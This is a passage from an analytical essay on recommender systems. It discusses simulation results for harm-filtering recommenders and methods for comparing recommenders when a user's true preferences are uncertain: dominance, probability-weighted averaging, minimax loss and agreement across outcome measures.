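|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Filter on chance of benefit | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Filter on expected loss | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Knows true preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

By the averages in the table, both filters closed about half of the gap between the standard recommender and the one that knows everyone's preferences, though the paper reports roughly two-thirds. The standard recommender's small advantage over no recommender is doubtful, because its average varied by more than that across the five runs. Stricter filters were not always better. When the researchers required a 90% chance of benefit, the recommender made no suggestions.

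The last column shows harm that an average can conceal. The standard recommender raised average utility but left almost as many travellers worse off (43.8%) as it helped. Only a simulation can count these people this directly, because nobody can observe the trip a real traveller would otherwise have taken. Even the recommender with full knowledge of preferences harmed some travellers, partly because it ignored traffic jams.

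Some of these travellers depart from perfect rationality by repeating their last choice out of habit, taking the first acceptable option, or giving losses extra weight. But they all have fixed true preferences, which the researchers assigned. The simulation can therefore test whether an algorithm serves people who have a ranking and act on it imperfectly, but not whether real people have one. The researchers acknowledge that they have not validated their travellers against data on individuals.

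We could simulate people who value a museum differently depending on where it appears in a list. But to score a recommender for them, we would have to decide which of those values counts, and the simulation wouldn't help us decide. Simulations are more informative when an algorithm fails. If a recommender can't help simulated users with a stable ranking that the designer knows exactly, there is little reason to expect it to help people whose preferences are less orderly.

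### Comparing recommenders without choosing one ranking

A designer can draw some conclusions without knowing which explanation of a user's behaviour is right. Suppose the designer has narrowed the plausible explanations to three: the user's clicks reflect what is good for her, her considered wishes do, or she has a taste for documentaries that she hasn't discovered. The table shows how much an evening with each of four recommenders would be worth to her.

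| Recommender | Her clicks are right | Her considered wishes are right | She has an undiscovered taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly thrillers | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| A mixture | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mostly documentaries | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Thrillers she has just seen | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The mixture and the new thrillers are both better than the repeated thrillers in every column. The designer can therefore reject the repeats without deciding which explanation is correct, much as Bernheim and Rangel accept only the comparisons on which a person's choices agree. The same reasoning applies to a user who has no ranking yet. If each column is a taste she could develop, the repeats are worse for her whichever one she develops.

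But many comparisons remain open. The designer can't choose among new thrillers, documentaries and the mixture by comparing them column by column, and that is probably the choice she cares about. Adding explanations can only leave more comparisons open. If she also allows that the user may love rewatching films, she can no longer reject the repeats. If she allows every reward function, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, she can't reject anything. Even the most cautious comparison therefore relies on a judgement about which explanations are plausible.

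To reach a verdict in more cases, the designer can assign each explanation a probability and average the results, as Evans and colleagues do. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the thrillers are worth 5.8 on average, the mixture 6.0 and the documentaries 5.2, so she chooses the mixture. But with 60%, 20% and 20%, the thrillers are worth 6.2 and the mixture is still worth 6.0, so a small change in the probabilities reverses the verdict. She cannot estimate these probabilities from any amount of behavioural data without some assumptions about the user's mistakes.

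Averaging also requires a unit of value to mean the same thing in every column, which is as hard to justify here as when comparing a user's earlier and later tastes. A designer who trusts neither the probabilities nor the units has little reason to rely on the average.

If the designer trusts only the units, she could choose the recommender whose largest possible loss is smallest. The mixture is never more than 2 units worse than the best option in each column, while either specialised recommender could be 5 units worse. This cautious rule works better here than it did when every reward function was possible, because the designer has ruled most of them out.

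Averaging is also harder to justify for a user without a ranking. If she has a taste she hasn't discovered, the 20% is a probability that the designer could get right or wrong. If nothing yet determines what she will like, there is no such fact to estimate, and the weights express how much the designer thinks each possible taste should count. The designer then has to defend them as a moral choice.

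A third approach is to look only for harms on which all the available measures agree. If a change to a recommender leads to fewer clicks, lower ratings, more regret, more cancellations and lower valuations, a designer has good reason to undo it, even if none of these measures is reliable by itself. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, for example, random recommendations did significantly worse than both personalised methods on every outcome measured, including clicks, enjoyment, feeling better off and willingness to pay.

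A test that requires every measure to show harm finds few harms. A feed that tempts people to stay longer than they want passes it, because clicks go up. The test can also miss harms by chance. If each of six measures has an 80% probability of detecting a harm, and their errors are independent, the probability that all six detect it is only about 26%. The designer could act when most of the measures agree, but she would then have to decide how much each one counts.

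All the measures can also miss the harm done when a recommender never shows a user what she would like much more. A user who has never seen a good documentary may click on thrillers, rate them highly, regret nothing and renew her subscription every year. She would probably ask for a fair amount of money to give the service up, even though another recommender could have shown her films she liked much better.
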